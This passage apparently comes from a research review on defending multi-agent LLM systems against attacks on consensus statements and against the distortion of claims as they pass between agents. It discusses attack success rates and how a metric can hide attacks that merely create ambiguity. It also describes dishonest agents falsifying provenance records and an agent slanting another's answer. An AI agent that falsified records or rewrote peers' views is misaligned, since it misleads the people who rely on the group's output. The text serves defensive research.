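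The third stage trains the consensus-writing model by reinforcement learning. The model writes six candidate statements for each example and receives a higher reward for those that use the required format, resemble the statement it would have written without an attack, and follow the majority of the participants. It needs this training because ordinary models are bad at counting opinions to find the majority. A program could probably count them more reliably, since the classifier has already labelled every opinion. The model would then only have to explain the result.

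With Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, the first two stages reduced the attack success rate to between 1.8% and 11.8%, and adding the training reduced it to between 0% and 1.9%. Against two other defences, which trained models on the original texts instead of the simplified ones, attack success rates still reached 44% and 34.4% on some groups of topics. When there was no attack, the full defence changed the stance of only 1.2% to 3.7% of statements.

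### Why the ambiguous statements matter

The low success rates leave out every pair in which either consensus statement was ambiguous. Suppose 100 groups support a policy. After an attack, 60 of their statements still support it, 30 have become ambiguous and 10 oppose it. Counting every change gives a success rate of 40%. Leaving out the ambiguous statements gives

$$\frac{10}{60+10}\approx 14\%.$$

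If all 40 changed statements had become ambiguous, the reported rate would be zero, even though the attack had cost 40 groups their conclusion.

Gudiño and colleagues exclude these cases because uncertain statements flip so easily, although including them makes the success rates much higher. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring how often an attack reverses a group's position, but an attacker who just wants to delay a decision needs only ambiguity.

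The exclusion can also hide a drawback of the defence. In the earlier example of a group that supports a policy by three to two, the detector would correctly delete the text that replaced a supporter's opinion, and the resulting tie would correctly count as ambiguous under the majority rule. The group would still lose its majority, and the reported success rate would not include the case.

For the same reason, the 1.9% can't be compared with the earlier success rates for systems without a defence, which include ambiguous statements. The researchers also warn that attackers can adapt to published defences, so good results against known attacks do not guarantee protection against new ones.

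### Summaries that separate argument from pressure

When a system has to summarise a discussion, it could at least explain why agents changed their answers. "Three of four agents now favour adoption" makes a much weaker case once readers know that two of them switched without anyone answering their concern about the sample size.

*Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses summaries of this kind in a debate system whose agents learn from past debates. After each round, a model writes two sentences. The first describes how the agents' positions are distributed and which agents have changed position. The second names the most influential argument, an unresolved disagreement or the social pressure behind the debate's direction. The researchers instruct the model to distinguish an agent that switched because of a stronger argument from one that gave up a position only it held,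 though no one had refuted it.

Other instructions are meant to keep the summary neutral. The model must refer to the majority and the minority rather than to particular agents, and it may not judge which side is right or mention numbers, answers or other details of the problem. This leaves little room to slant the facts, but such a summary can't replace the agents' answers, because a reader wouldn't learn from it that the systems had failed on 6 and 12 pages.

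The summaries mainly help the system find similar past debates, and Jin and colleagues did not test whether they describe the causes of changes correctly. The full system was on average 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points more accurate than ordinary debate on three small models. In the closest test of the summaries, average accuracy was 66.3% when the system took the state of the debate, including the summary, into account when choosing past debates, and 64.7% when it considered only how similar the questions were. The two versions also differed in several other ways, so the summary may account for less than that 1.6-point difference, or none of it.

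A summariser may also be unable to tell from a transcript whether argument or pressure changed an agent's answer. The agents that Batra and colleagues tested often leaned towards a new answer before writing any reasons for it. Many of those that Hao and colleagues tested changed their answers when they reconsidered alone, without argument or pressure from other agents. A summariser can more reliably report what is visible in the transcript, such as which objections nobody answered.

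### Attaching a record to each claim

A provenance record can stop readers from mistaking agent A's opinion for agent B's, though it doesn't prevent a slant. It might also make agents more careful about what they pass on.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this in chains of five agents. They started with short claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Each agent had to write a concise "verified" summary of what it had received, although it got no new evidence. In one version, agents passed on only text. In the other, they also passed on a record of the claim's source, its evidence, whether anything supported it, and how it had travelled through the chain. An automatic classifier compared each output with the original claim:

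| What agents passed on | Same meaning after one agent | Same meaning after five | Unsupported details after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, same model throughout | 74.7% | 62.7% | 31.1% |
| Text only, five different models | 93.5% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| Text and record, same model throughout | 98.1% | 97.0% | 2.1% |

The last column gives the average share of each output that neither the original claim nor the evidence supported. All five models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

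In the mixed chain, much of the damage occurred at one step. The share of claims that kept their meaning fell from 79.3% after the third agent to 41.6% after the fourth, which ran on Mistral 7B. The order of the models was fixed, so the experiment can't show whether Mistral would have done the same elsewhere in the chain. In a real system, a developer could at least use a record of each version to find such a step.

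The record's apparent benefit is very large, but it may come partly from the format. Agents that received only text wrote a new summary each time, while those that received a record completed a form with a separate field for the claim, which probably encouraged them to copy it. Testing the form without the source and evidence would show how much of the benefit comes from the form itself. If the form is responsible, it would still be an easy way to preserve a claim, though less useful when the next agent's job is to rewrite the text.

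The agents also made mistakes in the record, which they reproduced completely in 84% to 94% of cases at each stage. If the errors at different stages were independent, only about 60% of the chains would have a complete record at every stage. It would be better for a program to carry the record, especially since a dishonest agent could falsify it, as in the systems that Laws and colleagues studied.

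No agent in the test by Cao and Dou tried to mislead the others, and a single-sentence claim leaves little room to change the emphasis. The results are therefore good evidence about accidental drift but provide little evidence about deliberate slant.

### Marking edits

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends recording each message's sender, receiver, role and content, along with the evidence it cites, the task it delegates and whether anyone has verified the message. Investigators could then find out which agent introduced an unsupported claim, which agent failed to check it and which message spread it. The survey proposes this as a checklist for future systems and does not test it.

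The record would also need the earlier wording to expose a slanted revision, because a note that "A edited B's answer" could refer to a corrected spelling mistake or a reversed recommendation. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) describes a writing tool for people who work with an AI agent. The tool stores the request behind each edit and the wording before and after, and it colours the words in a document by their source. One user traced a puzzling passage to an overly vague instruction that had led the agent to change a second file as well. The evidence consists of feedback from three users, so it shows that such a history can help a careful reader, but not that it would protect a group of agents.

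*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) presents a method for cases where the records are missing and only the final text remains. Each agent's choice of words carries a hidden statistical signal with its own key. A program later scans the text for these signals to work out where one agent's writing ends and another's begins. In the reported tests, the method still worked well after someone had removed the agents' names, shifted the boundaries between passages or redacted private information.

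This method could be useful against an agent that writes under another's name. If A had rewritten B's whole answer, an investigator would find A's signal in a text attributed to B. A smaller edit would be harder to detect. "Adopt it unless someone objects" is five words, which may be too short for a statistical signal. If A moved B's own caveat to the end, the caveat would still carry B's signal.

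### Passing on the original

The simplest proposal is to show readers the original next to the revision. The best support for it is indirect, and comes from Wang and Mannby, who found that keeping the source passage in view protected nearly all the models they tested. But a passage that contains the answer is stronger evidence than a peer's opinion, so showing an aggregator B's original advice might not protect it as well.

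Giving agents more to read can also make them change right answers. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on pairs of agents in which one was right and the other wrong. It compared showing an agent only its peer's answer with showing it the peer's full text. With the full text, the share of wrong answers that agents corrected rose by 41.4 percentage points on medical questions, but the share of right answers that they kept fell by 37.9 points. On science questions, the first share rose by 41.8 points and the second fell by 28.6.

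The two effects averaged a gain of 1.7 points on the medical questions and 6.6 on the science questions, and both confidence intervals include zero. The full text clearly made agents more willing to change their answers, but it may not have made them better at deciding when to do so. Letting honest agents read each other's reasons had similarly mixed results in the groups that Magistrali and Shani studied. A test of the proposal should therefore compare readers who see the original, the revision or both, and count the right answers they abandon as well as the wrong ones they correct.

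Length is another problem, because developers often introduce summaries when the full answers no longer fit. A system could save space by giving the aggregator the original, such as B's four sentences, only when a comparison finds that the summary has changed the conclusion or the conditions.

### Asking the author to confirm

The system could also send A's revision back to B before anyone else reads it. If B rejected it, the system could pass on both versions, each under its own author's name, so that later readers would see that A and B disagreed. This would add at least one step per revision. None of the studies above tests this defence.

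How the system asks B would probably matter. "Is this your answer?" might lead B to mistake A's version for its own earlier view and defend it. It seems safer to show B its original answer and A's version, clearly labelled, and ask whether the conclusion, confidence or conditions have changed.

The system should also require an explicit yes. Few users of the platform that Low and colleagues studied revised the opinions their agents had submitted, but that doesn't show the rest agreed with every word. If silence counted as approval, the check would work like the default A wrote for the company, and A's version would go out unless someone objected.
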